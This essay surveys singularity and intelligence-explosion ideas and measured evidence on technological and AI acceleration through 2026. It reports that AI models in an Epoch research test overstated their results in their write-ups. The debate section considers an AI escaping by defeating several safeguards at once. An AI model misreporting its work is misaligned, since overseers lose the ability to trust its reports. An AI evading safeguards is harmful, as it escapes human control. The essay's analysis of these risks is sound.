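Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, also turned to the dangers in these years, as Yudkowsky did. In April 2000 he published an essay in *Wired* called "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". A conversation with Kurzweil in 1998 had persuaded him that the forecasts might be right, and he found them alarming. He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves, and because a small group with the right knowledge could use them to do enormous damage without rare materials or large factories. Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* reports that later that year he asked an audience, "Do we want to make a robotic intelligence that exceeds us?"

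Joy based his warning on the acceleration of technology in general. It would apply to an engineered disease even if AI never improved, and it doesn't require a machine to have goals. He wanted people to give up the most dangerous lines of research, a policy he called relinquishment. Yudkowsky answered such proposals in 2001 with the usual arguments that bans don't work, and in 2008 he still thought most of those arguments were correct.

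Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* put the two kinds of danger in one framework. It defined an existential risk as one that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Bostrom's list included nuclear war, engineered diseases, the misuse of nanotechnology and a badly programmed superintelligence. In his example of bad programming, people ask a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. His subjective judgement was that it would be a mistake to put the total risk of existential disaster below 25 percent.

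Some writers who worried about an AI's goals still saw a reason to build it sooner. In 2003 Bostrom argued that it might be better for superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology. If nanotechnology came first, humanity would have to survive both dangers in turn, but a good superintelligence that came first could remove the danger from nanotechnology. Yudkowsky had given the same reason for haste in 2000. The argument depends on how likely the superintelligence is to be good, and on whether nanotechnology is about to arrive.

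### Three schools whose strong claims conflict

By 2007 Yudkowsky thought that people were mixing up different ideas under the name "singularity". In an essay for MIRI (2007), he divided these ideas into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a stronger one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so people who judge by the recent past expect too little change | Change follows smooth curves, so one can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive, including AI | Kurzweil, John Smart |
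| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence and make the future different in kind | Nobody can predict what a more intelligent mind will do, so the future after that is completely unpredictable | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | More intelligent minds can find ways to become more intelligent still | Each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size, and intelligence surges far past the human level | Good, Yudkowsky |

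The core claims support each other. If technology accelerates, ways to improve intelligence will arrive sooner. Improved minds will then speed up technology further and will probably do things that nobody today would think of.

The strong claims conflict. Yudkowsky gave the example of someone who extends Moore's law past the arrival of superhuman AI to predict computers in 2099. If the future after superhuman AI arrives is completely unpredictable, the prediction has no basis. If there is an intelligence explosion, the prediction is far too low, because designers who think at the speed of transistors won't need two years for each doubling.

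Complete unpredictability also conflicts with a warning about AI, because nobody could then predict that a superintelligence would be dangerous, or that an AI designed to be friendly would stay friendly. Vinge had already retreated from the claim of complete unpredictability in 1998. Yudkowsky's warning requires a more limited prediction, that a machine will be good at achieving its goals, and some knowledge of what those goals are.

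Yudkowsky's three schools leave out Hanson's forecast of an economic speed-up. In 2013 he said he considered it a different thesis because Hanson had not tried to model a mind more intelligent than any person, or whether such a mind could invent a still more intelligent one. The distinction is fair, although a world economy that doubled every few months would also be a dramatic change.

### When does one improvement lead to another?

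The strong claim about an intelligence explosion depends on a number, which Yudkowsky's 2013 paper calls k by analogy with nuclear physics. Suppose each improvement makes possible k further improvements of the same size. A single improvement then leads, counting itself, to

1 + k + k² + k³ + …

If k is below 1, the total is 1/(1 − k) improvements, which is 10 for k = 0.9 and 100 for k = 0.99. If k is 1 or more, the total has no limit. A small difference in k can therefore determine whether the process fades out or continues.

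Yudkowsky's example was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 from layers of uranium and graphite. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the radiation doubled every two minutes. The growth was that slow because 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out late. Without them, the average was only 0.9946. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to give 1.0006, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi could keep the reaction under control because he understood this beforehand. Yudkowsky argued that nobody understands intelligence that well, so developers might keep adding computing power without knowing how close they were to a runaway.

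The example also shows that k alone does not determine how fast an AI improves. In both cases a doubling takes about 1,155 rounds, so the speed depends on how long each round lasts, which Ord later called the generation time. An AI could have k well above 1 and still improve slowly if each round required a new chip factory.

Yudkowsky sketched three outcomes. If k is below 1, there is a "fizzle", in which more intelligent machines find only slightly more to discover and aren't worth their cost. If k is slightly above 1, growth speeds up gradually across the whole economy, which is roughly how he understood Hanson's view. If k is far above 1, a single AI surges ahead of everyone else. For the last case he relied mainly on human evolution, where large gains in ability did not seem to need ever longer periods of selection. But evolution used the same simple method throughout, and we can't tell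 from its record how hard engineers or AIs will find the next step.

### Sandberg's nine meanings

Anders Sandberg's survey of singularity models lists nine meanings of "singularity", compared with Yudkowsky's three schools, and names some of the people who used them.

| Meaning | What happens | Proponents |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Kurzweil, Smart |
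| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of more | Flake |
| Intelligence explosion | Intelligent systems make themselves more intelligent, with strong feedback | Good, Yudkowsky |
| Superintelligence | A mind greater than human appears | The Singularity Institute |
| Prediction horizon | The future becomes impossible to predict | Vinge |
| Phase transition | A new form of organisation takes over, such as a posthuman society | Teilhard de Chardin, Turchin, Heylighen |
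| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection brings larger gains but also instability, and ends in a crisis | Sornette, West |
| Inflexion point | Progress stops speeding up and begins to slow down | The Extropian FAQ, Modis |
| Infinite progress | Some rate of progress becomes infinite at a finite date | Few, if any |

Some of these nine forecasts are compatible. One person could consistently expect self-improving technology as a cause, superintelligence as an event and a prediction horizon as a consequence. An inflexion point is compatible with almost any forecast in which progress has a limit. Yudkowsky complained that it was only a definition, with no argument attached and no implications.

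Sandberg adds that any of these changes might be local or global, and fast or slow. In a local change, a single machine or small group gets far ahead, while a global change takes place across the whole economy. These distinctions matter a great deal to anyone worried about AI, because a fast, local change would give other people the least chance to correct a mistake. But none of the nine meanings refers to what a superintelligence would want, the question that came to occupy Yudkowsky after 2000.

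### The Extropians' disagreement in 2026

On 9 January 2026 Yudkowsky, Sandberg, Max More and Natasha Vita-More, a designer and transhumanist writer, met online to debate AI. All four had written to the Extropians' list in the 1990s. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports the discussion, but its author describes himself as firmly in favour of AI, so it may underrepresent Yudkowsky's side.

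Yudkowsky holds that if anyone builds a superintelligence by current methods, everyone will die. He now regards Friendly AI as a failed project because it required designers to understand the mind they were making, and developers train today's language models without knowing in detail how they work. He proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be ready to bomb data centres in countries that broke it. He would consider the treaty a success if humanity survived, even if it led to a conventional war. In 2000, he was prepared to move his own project to China to escape regulation.

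Others in the debate replied that language models might only be tools for building the next kind of AI, whose reasoning people could inspect. They also preferred several imperfect safeguards to a demand for perfect safety. Combining safeguards works well when their failures are independent. If five safeguards each stop nine failures out of ten, only one in 100,000 gets past all five. But an AI trying to escape would search for a plan that defeats all five at once, so the true figure could be far worse. The safeguards are much more convincing while AI is not yet good at such planning, and developers could use that period to learn.

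People also suggested merging with AI or improving human brains as a safer path, much as Vinge had once hoped. Yudkowsky was sceptical, although in December 2002 he had written that he would like research organisations to work on human intelligence enhancement if anyone would provide at least $100 million a year.

More emphasised the risk of not building advanced AI, because everyone now alive is dying of old age and AI might help to prevent it. Ageing kills something like 40 million people a year, or about half a percent of the world's population. Even on the generous assumption that AI would end these deaths at once, a year's delay would save more of the people now alive than ageing would kill in that year if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than half a percentage point. Counting future generations strengthens the case for waiting. So More's argument is strong if the danger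 is very small or if a delay would do nothing to reduce it, and weak otherwise.

All four had discussed superhuman machines for decades, and More and Yudkowsky both want people to live much longer. They disagree mainly about how likely such a machine is to turn out badly and whether anyone could correct it afterwards. Vita-More said the four were good people who had known each other for decades, and yet "We're not aligned." She meant that people already live with differences in values and could do so with machines too. This comparison is reassuring only as long as no party is powerful enough to ignore the others.

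## Measured progress in technology generally, and in computing and AI

Broad acceleration and an AI takeoff should show up in different data. If technology as a whole is speeding up, inventions, productivity and incomes should grow faster from one decade to the next. In a takeoff, AI research should speed up because AI does more and more of the work. As of December 2026, the economy as a whole shows hardly any sign of acceleration. AI has improved very quickly, and AI systems now do part of AI research, but nobody has shown that progress would keep speeding up without adding ever more people and chips.

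### Huebner's count of innovations

The simplest way to look for acceleration is to count inventions. In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, Jonathan Huebner (2005), a physicist who worked for the US Navy, took 7,198 dated events from a published history of science and technology. He divided the number of events in each year since 1453 by the world's population. On his fitted curve, the rate peaks in 1873 at about 16 events a year per billion people and falls to about 6 by 2000. He concluded that technology was probably nearing an economic limit, beyond which inventions might be possible but would not be worth their cost. He estimated that the world had reached 85 percent of this limit in 2004 and would reach 95 percent in 2038.

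Huebner's early peak depends on dividing by population. *Discussion of Huebner Article* (Modis, 2005) described the finding as a decline in innovators as a percentage of the world's people. The number of innovations can still grow when that percentage falls, and Huebner noted that the twentieth century had more innovations than the nineteenth. Multiplying his curve by the population gives about 23 events in 1873, a maximum of about 41 around 1980 and 36 in 2000, so the total peaked about a century after the rate per head. The total is the more relevant figure because broad acceleration concerns how much the world changes, however many people it takes.

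Huebner's evidence for a limit is weaker. He compared his curve, which levels off, with an exponential that was fitted to the years before 1873 and doubles only about once a century. In 2004 the exponential is at 90 percent of the supposed limit and his curve is at 85 percent. A list of events is too rough a measure to distinguish two curves that close together.

The list also depends on what its editors thought important. They may overlook recent inventions whose importance is not yet clear, though Huebner worried that the book favored recent events, since it has 37 entries on space shuttle missions. Editors also have limited space. If the rate of important inventions had doubled every decade, about half of all the entries would have to come from the last ten years, and few editors would print such a book. In Arthur Magazine's *Entering a dark age of innovation* (2005), Eric Drexler recommended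 tracking capabilities, such as the speed of transport and the cost of computing, rather than counting inventions, and noted that only some capabilities had grown exponentially.

Huebner's second test was the number of patents granted per American each year, which peaked in 1916. Reason's *Creative Accounting* reports that the rate had halved by 1985 but recovered to 75 percent of its peak by 1999. By 2019 it was about 500 per million people, well above the old peak of less than 400. This recovery undermines Huebner's second reason for expecting a decline, but it doesn't show that progress has sped up, because patent counts also depend on the law and company strategy.

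### How many researchers each gain takes

Economists have measured how much research it takes to keep a technology improving. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from the equation

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Thorstad's eighteen-fold figure for Moore's law comes from a study by Bloom and colleagues, and it means that research productivity in chipmaking halved about every ten years. The study also found declines in agriculture and medicine, and calculated that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep its economy growing at the same rate. Doubling at that pace for a century would multiply the number of researchers by about 200, which no country could manage with people alone.

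Guzey, Rischel and colleagues argue in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that the result depends on how an idea is defined. Bloom and colleagues assume that one idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage. If one idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold between 1971 and 2014. In medicine, Bloom and colleagues use a different definition, counting the years of life that research saves. By this measure, research productivity fell for cancer and heart disease, but Guzey and colleagues find a slight rise if they assume that each additional year of life takes more ideas than the last.

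Bloom and colleagues admit that they chose their definition for convenience, and that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Forecasters still need the answer to that question, because Kurzweil predicted growth in percentages. Keeping the percentage constant took eighteen times the effort.

Guzey and colleagues have a better objection to generalising from single technologies, which is that a study of vacuum tubes would have found diminishing returns and missed the transistor. Bloom and colleagues respond with figures for the whole economy, which include the effects of new technologies. These figures rely on total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. Guzey and colleagues consider total factor productivity a very bad measure of innovation.

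*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) found that firms' patents per unit of research have increased over four decades, and that firms whose patents grow faster still tend to raise their productivity faster. The growth that patents don't explain has declined. If patents are a fair measure of ideas, then ideas have not become harder to find, research has kept its value, and something else has slowed the economy. That would be encouraging for anyone who expects more researchers, human or artificial, to speed up growth, although growth has still slowed.

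### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that a singularity was near. He used the term for a point after which improvements in computing and AI make growth across the whole economy accelerate rapidly. Robin Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *Failed Singularity Model* summarised the main assumptions: the amount of labour is constant, technology makes capital 10 percent more effective every year, and the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and information capital is 1.25. This elasticity measures how readily businesses replace workers with capital when capital gets cheaper.

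A standard equation shows why σ matters so much. Leaving out constants, output is

Y = [(A·K)^ρ + L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

K is capital, A is its effectiveness and L is labour. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative and labour sets a ceiling on output, however good the machines become. If σ is above 1, machines can eventually do nearly everything, and Y is close to A·K. If people then invest a constant share s of output, capital grows at a rate of about s·A, which rises by 10 percent a year because A does. Growth is therefore double exponential, even though the rate of innovation is steady and no machine designs a better one.

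The approach would be slow. In this equation the ratio of capital's income to labour's is (A·K/L)^0.2, so doubling the ratio takes a 32-fold increase in A·K. With 10 percent better technology and 3 percent more capital each year, that takes about 28 years. Economists should therefore see the change coming, and Nordhaus proposed six signs:

- capital replaces labour easily;
- productivity growth rises;
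- capital's share of income rises;
- capital grows faster than output;
- computers and software make up a growing share of capital;
- official statistics miss a growing part of productivity growth.

Hanson reports that in four of Nordhaus's six tests, the best estimates pointed away from a singularity. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. But his data predate today's AI systems. His tests also measure broad acceleration, so a takeoff could begin inside a few laboratories without changing any of the results.

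The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* continues the exercise with three of Nordhaus's signs and several others. Its twelve indicators for the United States stood as follows on 1 July 2026.

| Evidence of transformation | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; computing equipment as a share of all equipment; software's share of software and research assets; growth in electricity generation |
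| Neutral | Growth in output, total factor productivity, labour productivity and energy use; two measures of how much of an industry's income goes to capital along its whole supply chain |

The lab sees no decisive evidence of transformation, and the two results it labels strong are weaker than that label suggests. It compares each indicator with the values expected if its trend had gone flat in 2010, so a series that merely continues an old upward trend can count as strong evidence. In its notes, the lab describes both strong indicators as continuing such trends. The measures of growth, which are the most direct test of broad acceleration, are all neutral.

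Fortune (2026) reported in February that some economists see an AI-driven productivity revival, which these measures don't yet show. Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics noted that output in information and communication technology rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment there fell. We would expect this if AI were replacing labour, but the figures cover only one quarter and the industries closest to AI. The lab's later reading of labour productivity across the economy is in line with recent levels.

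### Growth in computing power and in AI's abilities

Computing for AI is growing far faster than the economy. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) report that the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue from AI chips had doubled about every 12 months in recent years, and they use this as a rough guide to growth in the number of AI chips. The world economy took about two decades to double. Revenue also depends on prices, so the number of chips may grow at a different rate, but a steady doubling time would mean exponential growth at a constant rate.

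METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, produces the best-known measure of AI's abilities. Its staff estimate how long a skilled person would need for various tasks, mostly in software, and find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, listed the results in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026).

| Year | Model | Length of task for a skilled person |
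|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | About 6 hours |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |

From 2022 to 2025 the length grew by factors of 8, 10 and 9 in successive years, doubling about every four months. This is very fast, but it is close to plain exponential growth. It is harder to tell whether the pace has increased since then. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR report from November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. When a model can do a day's work, testers need tasks that take people several days, and paying people to attempt them gets expensive.

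AI results in mathematics don't depend on such estimates. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored high enough for a gold medal by solving five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. A few years earlier, the best models were still making mistakes in school algebra.

Even people who follow AI closely have underestimated its progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over the 18 months to October 2026. AI researchers had expected slower progress, and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, had underestimated it by more. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. Progress can be faster than expected without accelerating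 if people expected a slowdown.

The same models still fall short at much ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI's progress, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. This helps explain how AI can advance so quickly while the economy changes slowly, since an office can't hand over a whole job to a system that does only most of it well. In addition, a solution to an Olympiad problem adds nothing to measured output, and a medicine designed with AI still takes years to test.

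### Can AI invent a training method?

An AI takeoff requires AI to improve AI, so the most relevant tests have models do AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch test of whether a model can invent a training method as good as one from a recent human paper it has never seen. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The models ran their own experiments, using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. The models overstated these results in their write-ups.

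Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but their training data already included the human method, so their results are little evidence of whether they could have invented it. Any test of this kind has the same problem, because each new model is trained on more recent papers and the testers have to keep finding newer methods.

Epoch's 15 percent score compares the models with a published success, so it doesn't show how they compare with human researchers in general. Most people who try to invent a training method don't produce one as good. Epoch has also tested only one method so far. A fairer comparison would give several human researchers the same starting point, time and computers. The overstated write-ups may be the more worrying result for anyone who wants to automate research, because if each round of research builds on the conclusions of the one before, false reports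 of success would waste later rounds.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports two case studies with a different design. Agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, spent six days on the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors judged the results. The agents completed all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both pieces of research. Two cases can't establish much, and authors may prefer their own approach. But both tests suggest that models in mid-2026 were much better at carrying out experiments than at deciding which ones were worth doing.

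### Has the loop already begun?

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that the takeoff had started, and cited scientists who felt two or three times as productive with AI. By August 2026 he was saying that the singularity had arrived. In *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun*, van Rooyen (2026) asked two South African experts about this claim, and they agreed on how to test it but disagreed on whether it was true. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that AI was writing much of the company's code and so was already speeding up work on the next models. Clark relied on a similar observation, that AI systems write code, write the tests for it and increasingly check it. In November, Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported experts' warnings that superintelligence could arrive in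 2027, because AI was speeding up research and might create a runaway loop.

These observations are good evidence that AI helps with AI research, but weaker evidence of how much it helps. People can badly misjudge their own productivity. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people's impressions of them may be no more reliable. The share of code that AI writes is also a poor guide to the speed of research. If coding takes 40 percent of a researcher's time and AI cuts coding time by 90 percent, research goes only about 1.6 times as fast.

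Computers have helped to design better computers for decades without producing a takeoff, so a takeoff depends on how strong the feedback is. Davidson and colleagues use much the same condition as Ord. Once AI does all the research, progress keeps accelerating if each doubling of research effort more than doubles what it produces. They apply this condition to three feedback loops.

| What AI improves | Main delay | Chance that this loop alone sustains acceleration |
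|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | About 50 percent |
| Chip designs and manufacturing technology | Many months to produce enough new chips | About 65 percent |
| Number of chips, with robots building the factories | Years to build a factory | About 80 percent |

For chips, past data gave about five doublings of computing per dollar for each doubling of research. Thorstad's figures for Moore's law imply almost the same ratio. Davidson and colleagues expect a lower ratio in future, because these data include spending on experiments as well as thinking, and because chips are nearing physical limits. For software, the fastest loop, their best estimate is 1.2 doublings, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The threshold of 1 is well inside that range, so we can't tell from this evidence whether software alone could produce a takeoff. The percentages are also judgements,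 and they leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles.

### Measures that would reveal either kind of acceleration

While companies are adding chips and people as well as AI help, fast progress in AI could come from any of them, so it does not prove a takeoff. The evidence would be clearer if progress sped up while spending and the number of human researchers grew no faster than before. If AI's abilities started to grow faster while the supply of chips grew at a steady rate, better methods would probably be the cause, and researchers could then ask how many of those methods came from AI.

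Tracking the automation of AI research requires records of which tasks people do and which AI systems do. Epoch AI has divided the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated from 0 to 5 how far current systems automate each one. Repeating the ratings every few months would show whether automation was spreading from coding to the choice of research questions. Companies could also publish the generation times that Ord asks for. Some already report whether their models have crossed thresholds that the companies set themselves. Google has one threshold for automating AI research and another for accelerating it, and the forecasting firm FutureSearch notes that Google lists both as not reached by Gemini 4 Argon. FutureSearch puts the chance that Google reports a crossing by late 2027 at roughly 30 percent. A company that sets its own thresholds has some reason to set them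 high, so outside tests with methods the models haven't seen would be more convincing.

The clearest sign of broad acceleration would be productivity growth that kept rising for many years, including in industries such as construction and health care that depend mostly on people and physical equipment. Faster transport, cheaper energy and longer lives would be more direct evidence than a list of inventions. These measures would lag behind a takeoff. A software feedback loop with a three-month delay could complete four rounds in a year, before a new chip factory was finished or a clinical trial had produced results.
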